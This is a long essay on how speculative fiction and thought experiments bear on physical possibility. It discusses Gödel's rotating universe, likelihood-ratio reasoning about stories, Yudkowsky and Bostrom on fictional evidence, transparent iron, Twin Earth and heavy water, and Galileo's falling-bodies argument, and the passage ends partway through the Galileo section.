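# What speculative fiction and thought experiments can show about physical possibility

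## Kinds of possibility, and when a story counts as evidence

Speculative fiction covers stories set in circumstances that differ from the known world, especially science fiction. A thought experiment is an imagined set-up that a scientist or philosopher works through to learn something, without carrying it out. Both describe things that nobody has seen, such as time machines or structures larger than planets, and when the description is vivid and consistent, readers tend to conclude that they could exist. Whether that conclusion follows is a question in the epistemology of modality, the branch of philosophy that asks how people can know what could, must or could not be the case.

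Philosophers call a situation conceivable for someone who can imagine or describe it without noticing a contradiction. But a contradiction can go unnoticed if it lies in a detail the description leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) describes this difficulty as a lack of friction. Without restrictions, people can imagine impossible things as easily as moving a couch across a room, so anyone who wants to learn from imagination has to say which restrictions make it trustworthy. Peter van Inwagen trusts it only for cases close to everyday life.

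### Five senses of "possible"

Much of the trouble comes from people using the word "possible" for different claims. A situation is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, and physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. Metaphysical possibility is usually taken to be narrower than logical possibility and broader than physical possibility. Philosophers call a claim metaphysically possible if it is true in at least one possible world, meaning a complete way things might have been. A standard example of something metaphysically impossible is a man, Franco, having parents other than his actual ones. This is consistent with the laws of logic, but on the view behind the example, his parents are essential to him, so anyone with different parents would be somebody else.

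The Stanford Encyclopedia entry includes a diagram of three nested ovals for kinds of possibility, with the physical inside the metaphysical and the metaphysical inside the logical. David Chalmers merges the middle oval with the outer one, and Sydney Shoemaker merges it with the inner one. The dispute matters little for a spaceship in a novel, because on the nested picture anything physically possible is also metaphysically and logically possible.

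Technical feasibility is narrower, covering only what someone could build or do with given means and time. No commercial flight gets from Rome to New York in under three hours because the available aircraft are too slow. The laws of physics allow a faster trip, since a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half.

The fifth sense comes from the philosopher of science John Norton, who describes the possible as "what our evidence positively allows" in *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists* (2022). A claim is empirically possible, relative to a body of evidence, if that evidence gives it some inductive support. Consistency with the evidence is not enough. The record of a few coin tosses doesn't contradict the existence of dinosaurs, but it has no bearing on it either, so relative to that record the existence of dinosaurs is not an empirical possibility. Norton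 also requires the evidence to come from actual experience, which rules out levitating wizards in other universes. He thinks logical and empirical possibility are the only two notions worth keeping.

Empirical possibility comes in degrees, and any cut-off between possible and impossible is a convention. Norton considers a cut-off probability of 0.001. Ten tosses of a fair coin without a head (1 in 1,024) would then count as impossible, but nine (1 in 512) would count as possible. He prefers to drop the cut-off and speak of stronger and weaker possibilities.

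One of Norton's examples, an Earth with two moons, shows how these senses of possibility differ. The idea involves no contradiction, and nothing about the essence of the Earth seems to rule it out. It is also physically possible, since gravitation allows a planet to have two moons, as Mars does. But it is not empirically possible given everything people now know, because they know the Earth has one moon. Nor is it technically feasible, as nobody has the means to put a second one in orbit. Empirical possibility depends on the evidence, and Norton points out that two moons become empirically possible if one sets aside the known facts about our own moon, or asks instead about an Earth-like planet of some distant star.

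### Possible according to which theory?

Defining physical possibility as consistency with the laws of nature is difficult because nobody has the full list of those laws. Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, therefore favours a definition relative to a theory. A possible world is physically possible according to a theory T if and only if it is consistent with T's physical laws, and a situation is physically possible according to T if it occurs in at least one such world. Nobody can say what the true laws permit, but the question of what would be possible if T were true often has a definite answer.

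The best current theories can't be pooled into a single standard of physical possibility. General relativity, which describes gravity, and the Standard Model of particle physics contradict each other when taken strictly. No world is consistent with both, so a standard that required consistency with both would make everything impossible. It is therefore better to compare what is possible under different theories, and to name the theory each time.

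The test is lenient. An empty universe passes it for every fundamental theory since the seventeenth century, because the equations have solutions with no matter in them. Gyenis gives a stranger example from quantum mechanics, in which someone glances at a partner asleep in bed and glances again two seconds later. The theory assigns an extremely small but non-zero probability to finding the partner levitating above the mattress, so levitation is consistent with its laws. The probability is so small that the event would never happen in the whole history of the universe. A physicist would call it impossible, and it is also impossible on Norton's empirical notion, since evidence that makes an outcome this improbable gives it no positive support.

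Some philosophers object that such examples prove nothing because they rest on idealizations, like perfectly rigid surfaces or particles without size. Gyenis replies that the question was what follows if the theory is true, and the fact that the theory is only approximately true doesn't change what follows. He seems right about the logic. In practice, checking whether a scenario is consistent with a theory is informative mainly when the answer is no. Conflict with a well-tested theory inside its proper domain is serious trouble for a scenario, but a great many scenarios are consistent with any such theory.

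### Gödel's universe

The logician Kurt Gödel produced the most famous example in 1949, when he found a solution of Einstein's equation for gravity in which a traveller can visit her own past. *Editor's Note* (Ellis, 2000) describes Gödel's universe, which neither expands nor contracts and is filled evenly with matter that rotates everywhere at the same rate. If ω is the rate of rotation, Einstein's equation requires the cosmological constant (a term that acts like a uniform energy of empty space) to equal −ω², the opposite sign to the usual one, and the density of matter to be proportional to ω².

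Each point of a spacetime has a light cone, the set of directions open to something that moves no faster than light. In Gödel's universe the cones tip over with distance from any chosen axis, and far enough out they tip so much that a circle around the axis becomes a permitted path into the future. Someone who followed it would return to the event she set out from without ever outrunning a light ray. Physicists call such a path a closed timelike curve. One passes through every event in this universe, because every place and time in it is like every other. Later work showed that no path of free fall closes up on itself, so the traveller would need an engine.

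In his philosophical essay of the same year, which *On Gödel and the Nonexistence of Time* (Passon, Benzmüller and Falkenburg 2023) reprints, Gödel parenthetically described the cosmological solutions of the gravitational equations as "all possible universes". This is the theory-relative definition of possibility, with general relativity as T. He went on to argue from the mere possibility of his universe that time is not real.

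Gödel's solution does not describe our universe. Light from distant galaxies is redshifted in a regular pattern that reflects cosmic expansion, whereas galaxies in a non-expanding universe like Gödel's would show no systematic redshift. Gödel said so himself in the technical paper. His kind of time travel is therefore physically possible according to general relativity but, as Gyenis concludes, not empirically possible, since the total evidence compels the view that Gödel's universe is not ours. This conclusion covers only Gödel's solution. Other solutions with closed timelike curves could describe a limited region of a universe like ours, and the redshifts of galaxies do not settle whether such regions exist.

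Whether the universe rotates at all is a separate question that physicists are still studying. Szigeti, Szapudi and colleagues proposed in *Can Rotation Solve the Hubble Puzzle?* (2025) that a very slow cosmic rotation could explain why two ways of measuring the present expansion rate disagree, one giving about 73 and the other about 67 kilometres per second per megaparsec. Their rate of 0.002 radians per billion years is about one turn every three trillion years. They estimate that this is close to the fastest rotation that avoids closed timelike curves, so the proposal would not allow Gödel's time travel even if it were correct.

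Our universe probably does not rotate fast enough to allow closed timelike curves, or time loops. Benetti, Cook and Carneiro (2025), in *Can cosmic rotation resolve the Hubble tension?*, fitted a fully relativistic rotating model to the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the sky. Their rotation parameter must stay below 1 at all times to exclude time loops, and because it was larger in the past, its present value must be below about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. The data put it below 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence and are consistent with zero. The fit only searched values that exclude time loops, so it could not have detected a universe that has them, but within that range the data favour values well below the limit.

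### What a printed story adds

Gödel could check his universe against an equation, whereas a novelist usually has only a plot to check an invention against. If a novel describes a device, the novel's existence, like any fact, might be evidence about whether the device is physically possible.

Evidence favours a claim to the extent that one would expect it more if the claim were true than if it were false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To apply it, state the prior belief as odds and multiply:

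odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 strengthens the claim, a ratio below 1 weakens it, and a ratio of exactly 1 does neither. Norton regards this probabilistic measure of support as only one of several, and denies that probabilities are always available. The figures that follow are made up and serve only to show the structure of the calculation.

If a publisher chooses manuscripts for their plot and prose, she might print 5% of those whose central device is possible and 5% of those whose device is impossible. The likelihood ratio is then 0.05/0.05, or 1, so a reader who gave the device a 10% chance of being possible before reading the book should still give it 10% afterward, however gripping the story is.

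Suppose the publisher now sends every manuscript to a specialist, who rejects 80% of the impossible devices and mistakenly rejects 10% of the possible ones. With a prior of 10%, 100 of every 1,000 manuscripts have possible devices, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 have impossible devices, and 180 of those pass. So 90 of the 270 manuscripts that pass, or about 33%, have possible devices. A possible device is 4.5 times as likely to pass as an impossible one (0.9/0.2), so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:2.

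All of the evidence comes from the specialist's check, not from the novel's prose, characters or sales, so someone who could ask the specialist directly would not need the novel. A rejection is stronger evidence here than a pass. A rejected device has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.8, or one eighth, so its probability falls from 10% to about 1.4%. If a second specialist who judges independently and equally well also passes a device, its probability rises from 33% to about 69%. A second specialist who merely trusts the first adds nothing. The effect is somewhere in between if both specialists tend to miss the same errors, as two physicists might with a biological absurdity.

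The ratio can also drop below 1. If impossible devices are more spectacular, and the publisher prints 6% of them but only 4% of the possible ones, then appearing in print lowers the odds that a device is possible by a third, taking a 10% probability down to about 7%.

### Generalizing from fictional evidence

These examples assumed a 10% prior without justifying it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, has argued that we have no grounds for giving most fictional scenarios such a prior. He wrote his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, on the website Read the Sequences, out of irritation that people replied with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* whenever he raised the subject of advanced AI.

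His complaint begins with the fact that a novelist has to pick one outcome, while a forecaster can spread probability over many. Yudkowsky parodies a story written the forecaster's way, with a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20%, and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%. Nobody would read such a story, so the author settles every detail, including those she has no information about. The story then gets a short title, which makes all those details feel like a single idea.

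The argument also depends on the size of the space from which the bundle comes. Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, where one bit is a likelihood ratio of 2. He treats the *Matrix* scenario as a 100-bit proposition, which means its odds are about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰ before any evidence. After 98 bits of evidence the odds are 1 to 4, and the scenario is worth considering. Six more bits would make them 16 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find the hypothesis, and very little to confirm it afterward. Someone who opens with "will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped the first 98 bits. The specialist's approval in the publishing example, with its likelihood ratio of 4.5, provides a little over two bits.

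The figure of 100 bits is rhetorical, and it fits forecasts better than claims of possibility. A forecast that events will unfold as they do in a particular film is extremely specific. The claim that some machine could do what the film's machine does is much broader and can start with far better odds. Both claims still need a reason to pick the story's mechanism over its rivals, and novelists usually pick it because the story needs it.

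Yudkowsky also says that people who know a story is invented still use it as though it were a historical case. He once did this himself. In a discussion of brain-computer interfaces, somebody cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel who had the most advanced equipment but did not seem very powerful, and Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware. He then realized that there were no facts about the character to argue over. The defensible statement was that Vinge chose to write him that way, for reasons that may or may not have included Vinge's best guess about the technology. That choice is evidence, with whatever modest weight Vinge's judgement deserves.

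In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) suggests that if people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, they will overrate scenarios that make good stories. He calls this the good-story bias. His example is human extinction that comes suddenly, with no warning and no successor civilization. It may be much more probable than an invasion that human heroes repel, but it would make a dull film, so hardly anyone has seen it on screen and it feels far-fetched. His remedy is to shift some credence from the dramatic hypotheses to the boring ones. Bostrom presents the bias as a supposition and calls the data on how people misjudge risks ambiguous, so the size of the correction is unknown. Its direction is easier to accept, because studios do choose scripts for drama.

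### What details cost

Every detail a scenario needs is one more thing that could be wrong. If a scenario depends on ten independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. At 90% each, it is about 35%, and at 95%, about 60%. Yet experiments have found that people tend to judge a scenario as more likely when it has more detail, because a fuller picture feels more real.

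Adding details lowers a story's probability much less when the details support one another than when they are independent. If the first of ten details has an 80% chance of being true, and each of the other nine is 97% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are true is about 61%. If the other nine all follow from the first, the chance stays at 80%. Details can also rule each other out. A dress can be red all over or green all over, but not both at once. Likewise, the parts of a device may each be physically possible even though no single object could combine them.

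Only the probabilities of details that affect the answer should be multiplied together. The colour of the heroine's earrings, for example, has no bearing on whether her ship can fly. Bostrom's paper has a good example for practice, an eleven-step argument, which he calls a "suggestive narrative", that competition might eventually breed out everything people value. If the steps were independent and each were 80% likely, the probability that all eleven hold would be about 9%. But some steps only draw distinctions or recall facts about biology, and others are conditional on earlier steps, so the actual figure is higher. Estimating it requires assessing each step in turn.

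Removing details has the opposite effect. The claim that a particular engine, running on a particular principle, would work can never be more probable than the claim that some engine could do the job. A physical law may therefore rule out the mechanism in a novel without ruling out the broader claim, and showing that some engine could do the job does not show that the novel's engine would work.

### Stories as a source of hypotheses

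A defender of fiction can accept all of this arithmetic and still object that it addresses the wrong question, because stories that are poor evidence for a hypothesis may still be a good place to find one. A story with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the probability of a device, but it may be the reason anyone works out that probability. Even Bostrom allows that fiction can give people some imaginative sense of disasters they have never lived through, and cites Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* and the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

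Yudkowsky replies, in what he considers his most serious charge, that borrowed imaginings stop people from using their own imagination. People who start a debate from robot armies will go on to ask who wins, and may never ask whether there would be armies. That is a good reason to treat a story as one possibility on a list, and to write down the nearby alternatives before testing any of them, but a weaker reason to leave it off the list.

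Gödel's universe shows how much people can learn from an imagined world when they treat it this way, even if they don't believe it is real. According to Ellis, trying to understand what had gone wrong with time in that universe led Roger Penrose, Stephen Hawking and others to a precise theory of cause and effect in curved spacetime, which became crucial to their work on singularities. In 2025, two teams of cosmologists were still comparing more slowly rotating models based on Gödel's with measurements of the sky.

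## Transparent iron and Twin Earth: imagined substances checked against chemistry

Philosophers have argued for decades about how much people can learn by imagining a material that nobody has made, and they often use the example of transparent iron.

### Yablo's test and van Inwagen's reply

Stephen Yablo proposed in 1993 that a person can conceive of a claim p if she can imagine a world that she takes to verify p. Nobody can imagine a world in full, so Yablo allows her to leave some details unspecified. She can imagine a tiger without counting its stripes, as long as she imagines it as having some definite number of them. Conceiving of p gives her evidence that p is possible, although she may later learn something that defeats this evidence.

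Peter van Inwagen replied in 1998 that people often think they have done this when they haven't. He asks the reader to imagine a Nobel Prize ceremony at which the winner gives thanks for support during a long search for transparent iron, then holds up something that looks like a chunk of glass. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, quote his verdict that the imagined world is neither one that contains transparent iron nor one that lacks it. The reader has imagined what the object looks like but not what it is made of. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* points out that the scene would fit a hoax or a parody of a Nobel ceremony just as well, so it gives almost no reason to favor transparent iron over those alternatives. Van Inwagen thinks that imagining transparent iron would require imagining its structure in the kind of detail physicists use to explain superconductivity.

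The same thing happens in mathematics. In *The Modal-Knowno Problem*, Fischer and Leon discuss Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. We can easily imagine scientists around a computer shouting that they have found a counterexample, and just as easily imagine them dejected because they have found none. Neither scene is evidence about whether a counterexample exists. To get such evidence, we would have to imagine the number itself, or at least something that makes its existence more probable.

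Van Inwagen was moderately sceptical about what people can know to be possible. He says they know that a table could have stood two feet to the left, but can't know whether things far from everyday concerns are possible. He compares this to eyesight. People who judged nearby distances well were badly wrong about the distance of the stars because they trusted their eyes beyond the range where eyes are reliable. He explains the error about possibility with a map that marks some islands as uninhabitable but doesn't claim to mark them all. A contradiction rules out a scenario, much as a mark is good evidence that nobody can live on an island. But a scenario with no known contradiction may still be impossible, just as an unmarked island may be uninhabitable.

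Seddon's *Logical possibility* (1972), which van Inwagen often referred to, argued that a thing's properties are so connected that nobody can change one and keep all the rest. Seddon's example is a bar of iron that floats in water. Solid iron is about 7.9 times as dense as water, so the bar would need either much lighter atoms or much wider gaps between them. Atoms that light would not be iron, which is by definition the element with 26 protons. If the gaps were wider instead, the atoms would have to sit about twice as far apart as they do, and at that distance they would hardly bond, so there would be no bar. Fischer and Leon think such details give a serious reason to doubt the imagined case until somebody shows how to accommodate them, though they don't call them a proof of impossibility.

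*Van Inwagen's Nod to John Seddon* (2021) goes further and concludes that the world leaves so little room to alter things that exotic thought experiments are generally unreliable. It applies this to carnivorous rabbits. A rabbit's teeth, gut, tail and birth rate all suit a plant-eating prey animal, and an animal with all of them changed would no longer be a rabbit. This case is much weaker than the one about iron. The density of iron follows from a few measured numbers, but nobody can calculate what the descendants of rabbits might come to eat. Snowshoe hares, which belong to the same family as rabbits, scavenge carcasses in the Yukon winter, as Michael Peers and colleagues reported in 2018. An animal built much like a rabbit can therefore eat some meat, though scavenging doesn't make it a predator.

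### Why a thick sheet of iron is opaque

Van Inwagen set his standard of detail so high because he was asking about metaphysical possibility. The narrower question of whether known physics allows transparent iron is much easier to answer.

Electrons in a solid can only have energies within certain ranges, called bands. In silica glass, electrons completely fill one band, and the next starts about 9 electronvolts higher in energy. A particle of visible light, called a photon, carries between about 1.7 and 3.1 electronvolts, which is too little to lift an electron across this gap, so the light passes through. Iron has no such gap. Its highest occupied bands are only partly full, with empty states directly above the filled ones, so electrons there can absorb energy in any amount. These conduction electrons, which also carry electric current, move with the light's electric field, reflecting about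 half of the light and turning the rest into heat.

The light that enters the metal fades by a factor of e, about 2.7, over a depth of

d = λ / 4πk

where λ is the wavelength and k is the extinction coefficient, which physicists measure for each metal. For iron in green light, λ is 550 nanometres and k is about 3, so d is about 15 nanometres. A three-inch sheet is about five million times thicker than that, and the fraction of light that gets through is roughly 1 in 10 to the power of two million. Even three thousandths of a millimetre would be enough to block everything. If all the light the Sun will ever emit fell on iron of that thickness, the formula predicts that not one photon would reach the other side.

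According to the quantum theory of solids, a three-inch sheet of solid metallic iron that is transparent to visible light is physically impossible. The only important detail missing from the imagined Nobel ceremony was whether the material had a gap in its electron energies.

### Which kinds of transparent iron survive

The calculation rules out only some kinds of transparent iron. An iron film 10 nanometres thick, or a few dozen atoms, lets through about a quarter of green light. Physicists make such films by letting iron vapour settle on glass, and have to protect them from air because the outer few nanometres would soon turn to oxide. The vapour is almost perfectly clear because its separate atoms have no bands and absorb only certain precise wavelengths, which astronomers see as dark lines in sunlight.

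Iron compounds can be transparent because the iron atoms in them may have given up or shared the electrons that would make the metal opaque. Crystals of iron borate, for example, are green, transparent and weakly magnetic at room temperature. Calling them transparent iron is like calling aluminium oxynitride, a hard, clear ceramic that manufacturers sell for armoured windows, "transparent aluminium". Admirers of the film *Star Trek IV* (1986), in which the engineer Scotty trades a material of that name for supplies, sometimes cite this ceramic as a real example. But it is a compound of aluminium, oxygen and nitrogen, not metallic aluminium, just as rust is a compound of iron and not the metal itself.

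Pressure can make a metallic element transparent without adding anything to it. Yanming Ma, Mikhail Eremets and colleagues reported in 2009 that sodium becomes transparent at about two million atmospheres. The squeezed atoms force the electrons into the spaces between them, which opens a band gap. This refutes the general claim that no metallic element can ever be transparent. The same pressure wouldn't make iron transparent, since iron is still a metal in the Earth's inner core, where the pressure is over three million atmospheres.

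Van Inwagen suggests that one might vary Planck's constant and the strength of the electromagnetic force as well as the pressure. The Finnish article *Empiiriset elementit modaaliepistemologiassa* quotes the passage. If the electromagnetic force were weaker, atoms would be larger and their electrons would have lower energies, but all those energies, including the ones in the pigments of the eye, would shrink by about the same factor. Iron would still have no band gap. Light would penetrate further into it, but the force would have to be more than a thousand times weaker for a useful amount to get through three inches. Atoms would then fall apart at a fraction of a degree above absolute zero, so there would be no observers.

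### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) describes a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes has a long and complicated chemical formula, abbreviated to XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, quenches thirst and falls as rain, and people there call it "water". In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argues that an Earthling and her double on Twin Earth, with the same thoughts and images in their heads, would still have meant different things by "water", one H₂O and the other XYZ. He concludes that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, a view called semantic externalism.

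Around 1990, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn objected that chemistry rules out XYZ. Formulas like H₂O belong to a theory that connects a substance's composition to its behaviour. Molecules with a long formula would be heavy, and a liquid made of them would not evaporate at ordinary temperatures, so Twin Earth would have no clouds. In Kuhn's view, a space traveller who did find XYZ should report home that something is badly wrong with chemical theory, rather than that "water" means something else there.

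Real molecules mostly support Kuhn's view. Water behaves oddly because its molecules are tiny and their hydrogen atoms attract the oxygen atoms of neighbouring molecules. Without this attraction it would be a gas at room temperature, like methane, whose molecules have almost the same mass. There are not many small molecules, so chemists can go through them looking for a twin. One of the closest on paper is hydrazine, which has two nitrogen atoms and four hydrogen atoms.

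| | Water (H₂O) | Heavy water (D₂O) | Hydrazine (N₂H₄) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of one molecule (hydrogen atom = 1) | 18 | 20 | 32 |
| Freezing point | 0 °C | 3.8 °C | about 2 °C |
| Boiling point | 100 °C | 101.4 °C | about 114 °C |
| Density at 25 °C (grams per cubic centimetre) | 0.997 | 1.104 | about 1.00 |

Hydrazine is a clear liquid that matches water quite well on three of these measures, but it is also corrosive, poisonous and used as rocket fuel. A scenario can therefore be right about several properties of a substance and badly wrong about the ones it doesn't mention.

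Plants split water to get hydrogen and release its oxygen into the air, so XYZ would also have to contain oxygen for plants on Twin Earth to produce the oxygen that people there breathe. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri state Putnam's premise carefully, requiring only that Twin Earth be as similar to Earth as the difference in its liquid permits. Under known chemistry and biology, a Twin Earth whose liquid was not water could not be very similar to Earth.

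### Heavy water

Heavy water is the best test of Kuhn's objection because it is about as similar to ordinary water as a different substance can be. Its hydrogen is deuterium, an isotope whose nucleus contains a neutron as well as a proton. It has the same number of electrons as ordinary water, in nearly the same arrangement, so if any other substance could match water in every respect, heavy water should.

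Heavy water is easy to tell apart from ordinary water. Its molecules are 11% heavier but take up almost the same space, so the liquid is about 11% denser, and an ice cube of heavy water sinks in ordinary water. Heavy water freezes at 3.8 °C because deuterium's heavier nucleus vibrates less, so the molecules bind to one another slightly more tightly. Researchers in Jerusalem and Prague reported in 2021 that people find it slightly sweet, and traced the effect to the receptor that responds to sugar.

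The biological effects of heavy water are worse. Reactions that break a bond to hydrogen can run several times slower when the hydrogen is deuterium, which disrupts processes such as cell division. In experiments, mammals became sterile when heavy water replaced about a quarter of the water in their bodies, and rats that drank only heavy water died when it approached half. People like us could not live on a Twin Earth with oceans of heavy water.

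Putnam also sets his story in 1750 so that nobody can do the chemistry that would distinguish XYZ from water. People then could still have told heavy water from ordinary water by measuring its density with a brewer's hydrometer or its freezing point with a thermometer. XYZ is supposed to differ from water far more deeply than heavy water does, yet to show no difference at all outside a modern laboratory.

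### Does Putnam need XYZ to be physically possible?

Putnam's conclusion is about language, so a defender might say that chemistry is irrelevant because XYZ only has to be metaphysically possible, and it could exist if the laws of nature were different. Fischer and Leon give two replies to this kind of argument. If the only reason to think the laws could differ is that we can conceive of it, the original doubt still applies. And if the laws did differ, we would need a reason to think that the things in the story could still exist under them. The second reply is a particular problem for Twin Earth because in Putnam's story a spaceship flies there from Earth, so the altered laws would have to allow XYZ while leaving Earth, its oceans and its chemists exactly as they are.

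A better defence is to drop XYZ and use real substances. Putnam's general point requires only two substances that speakers can't tell apart but that differ in chemical makeup, and mineralogy has supplied such pairs. People called red spinel "ruby" until mineralogists learned to separate the two in the eighteenth century, and the Black Prince's Ruby in the British crown is a spinel. Experts then concluded that the stone had never been a ruby, as Putnam would expect. But in 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that jade, which Putnam himself discusses, consists of two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and people went on calling both of them jade. These two cases suggest that the nature of a substance sometimes, but not always, fixes what a word refers to.

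Real pairs can't do everything that Twin Earth does, however. Putnam wanted two speakers who are exactly alike inside, but the human body is about 60% water, so a double full of XYZ would differ from her counterpart in most of her molecules. A substance that stays outside the body avoids this problem, and Putnam offers a version in which Twin Earth's pots and pans are made of molybdenum instead of aluminium, supposing that only an expert could tell the metals apart. He adds that this could be true for all he knows, but molybdenum is nearly four times as dense, so a cook would notice on lifting the pan. The mistake is a small instance of what van Inwagen complains about, though it does Putnam little harm because anyone can replace the metals with a better-matched pair.

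Kuhn's objection therefore rules out XYZ as Putnam describes it and does not refute semantic externalism. But it weakens one piece of evidence for externalism, people's confident judgement that XYZ would not be water. If XYZ turned up, chemists would have to revise the theory that gives formulas their meaning, and it is hard to say what people would then call water.

### How much detail is enough?

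Heimir Geirsson objects that van Inwagen's standard would rule out the everyday knowledge van Inwagen wants to keep. Nobody can specify every molecule in a room where the table stands two feet to the left. To know that Kennedy could have died of natural causes, one might have to work out whether Jackie would still have married Onassis. Dohrn, in *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete*, agrees that such demands are excessive but thinks they are based on something correct. He dismisses the question about Onassis but is uncertain about van Inwagen's example of a naturally purple cow. Van Inwagen asked whether cow DNA could code for a purple pigment and for its placement in the coat.

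Dohrn's explanation uses Yablo's tiger. People imagining a tiger may leave the number of stripes open, but if they could do this with any awkward detail, the test would be trivial. He proposes that one may leave a detail open when there is a close enough precedent among things already accepted as possible. For the purple cow, he looks for the purple animals most like cows and settles on the mandrill, a monkey whose skin has colours ranging from red to blue. He thinks this should raise one's confidence somewhat, without deciding the question. The precedent is more useful once we know that the mandrill's blue comes from the way fibres in its skin scatter light, with no blue pigment involved. Van Inwagen's demand for a pigment was therefore too narrow, although the mandrill is a better precedent for a cow with a purple muzzle than for one with purple fur.

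Dohrn's method gives the right answer for the thick sheet of iron, because the nearest precedents, other bulk metals at ordinary pressure, are all opaque. But he also lets people reason through a series of scenarios, each similar to the one before, with confidence dropping along the way. This can go badly wrong if confidence doesn't drop fast enough. An iron film 10 nanometres thick lets light through, and adding one more layer of atoms makes hardly any difference. Someone who repeated this step a few hundred million times would wrongly conclude that a sheet three inches thick is transparent. Fischer and Leon raise the same objection to a related principle of Joshua Rasmussen's. An object that can weigh ten pounds may be unable to weigh eleven, because its frame would collapse.

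*Van Inwagen's modal skepticism* (Hawke 2011) defends van Inwagen with a "safe explanation" theory. As Dohrn describes it, a person who wants to show that p is possible must imagine a scenario whose description logically entails p, and each statement in that description must be less controversial than p. Knowledge of possibility thus builds outward from everyday cases. Dohrn objects that individually uncontroversial statements can be controversial together. Nobody doubts that a sheet could be solid iron, that one could be three inches thick, or that one could be transparent. Only the combination is disputed, and it entails that transparent iron is possible. Dohrn seems right. Hawke's rule excludes scenarios with one outlandish assumption, but it doesn't exclude those that combine incompatible properties, which were Seddon's worry.

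Yablo and van Inwagen both assume that to learn that something is possible, one must imagine a possible world that contains it. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri challenge this assumption. If a possible world is a possibility so specific that it settles every question, it is not obvious that there are any. Perhaps every possibility can be divided into more specific ones without end, as some think every stretch of time can be divided into shorter ones. Even if there are possible worlds, Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri see no reason why knowledge of possibility should have to depend on them.

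They prefer Timothy Williamson's account, on which p is possible if supposing p would not lead to a contradiction. One supposes that p is true, works out what else would then be the case, and looks for a contradiction. Failing to find one can be good evidence if the search was thorough. But a thorough search requires filling in details, so something like van Inwagen's demand comes back. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri think it gets harder to meet the further a scenario is from the actual world, because less of what people know about the actual world still applies.

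This measure of distance differs from van Inwagen's. A universe containing only two metal spheres orbiting each other is very far from everyday life, but people can say a lot about it because they hold the laws of nature fixed and know how metal spheres behave. If the laws change, people lose most of that knowledge. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri conclude that it is hard to know whether something like transparent iron is possible in the broad metaphysical sense. They decline to claim that nobody could ever know, because they think humility about distant possibilities should also apply to claims about what is unknowable.

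## Galileo's falling bodies: how much an imagined experiment established

People who think that imagination can teach us about nature usually cite Galileo's argument about falling bodies. The argument, from his dialogue *Two New Sciences* (1638), seems to overturn a law of physics without a physical experiment. Physicists later confirmed Galileo's conclusion by experiment, but that leaves open how much of it the imagined experiment had established.

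In the dialogue, Salviati speaks for Galileo, Simplicio defends Aristotle, and Sagredo is an intelligent layman. According to Simplicio, the disputed law is that bodies fall through the same medium at speeds proportional to their weights, so a stone ten times as heavy falls ten times as fast. Fowler reprints the passage in *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*. Sagredo says he has tried the experiment, and that over a drop of 200 cubits a cannonball of 100 pounds or more beats a half-pound musket ball by less than a span. Salviati replies that he can prove the law false "even without further experiment".

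Galileo's character Salviati first gets Simplicio to agree that every falling body has a natural speed, which only a force or some resistance can change. He then imagines a large stone that falls at a speed of eight and a small one that falls at four. If someone ties them together, the slow stone should hold back the fast one, so the pair should fall at less than eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so by Aristotle's law it should fall at more than eight. Salviati concludes that large and small bodies fall at the same speed, provided they have the same specific gravity, or weight for a given volume.

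### The premises in symbols

Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on Free Falling Bodies*, writes S(w) for the speed of a body of weight w. This notation already contains a tacit premise, because it makes sense only if weight alone fixes the speed. The argument then needs three more:

1. Heavier is faster: if w₁ > w₂, then S(w₁) > S(w₂).
2. Speeds average: if S(w₁) > S(w₂), then S(w₁) > S(w₁ + w₂) > S(w₂).
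3. Weights add: w₁ + w₂ > w₁.

Take any two stones with w₁ > w₂. By premise 1 the heavier stone falls faster, so by premise 2 the tied pair falls more slowly than the heavier stone. By premise 3 the pair weighs more than that stone, so by premise 1 it falls faster than the stone. The derivation never uses Aristotle's exact proportion, so it applies equally to the view that weight makes only a slight difference.

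A contradiction shows that at least one premise is false, but not which one. Galileo rejects premise 1, but the false premise could instead be his tacit assumption that the tied stones count as one body. He applies premise 1 to the pair as a single body with one weight, but premise 2 to two bodies, each with its own speed and pulling on the other.

### One body or two?

Schrenk defends Aristotle by arguing that no contradiction follows whether the tied stones count as one body or two. If they have become one body, that body has its own natural speed, higher than either stone's, and premise 2 is false. If they are still two bodies, the lighter does slow the heavier and the heavier does speed up the lighter, but nothing weighs w₁ + w₂, so premise 3 doesn't apply.

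Simplicio comes close to this objection when he says that the small stone must add weight to the large one. Salviati answers that a handful of hemp adds weight to a stone on a balance but can't press on it while both are falling, just as you can't stab a man with a lance while he runs away as fast as you chase him. As Schrenk points out, this reply gives Aristotle's defender the rule he needs, that stones become one body if joined at rest but remain two if joined in mid-fall.

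Cargile (2021), in *Galileo's Law*, similarly argues that a full box of cards is one falling body, and that a law about falling bodies does not apply to each card inside the box. He is right that "heavier is faster" doesn't contradict itself. It leads to a contradiction only when combined with the premise about averaging.

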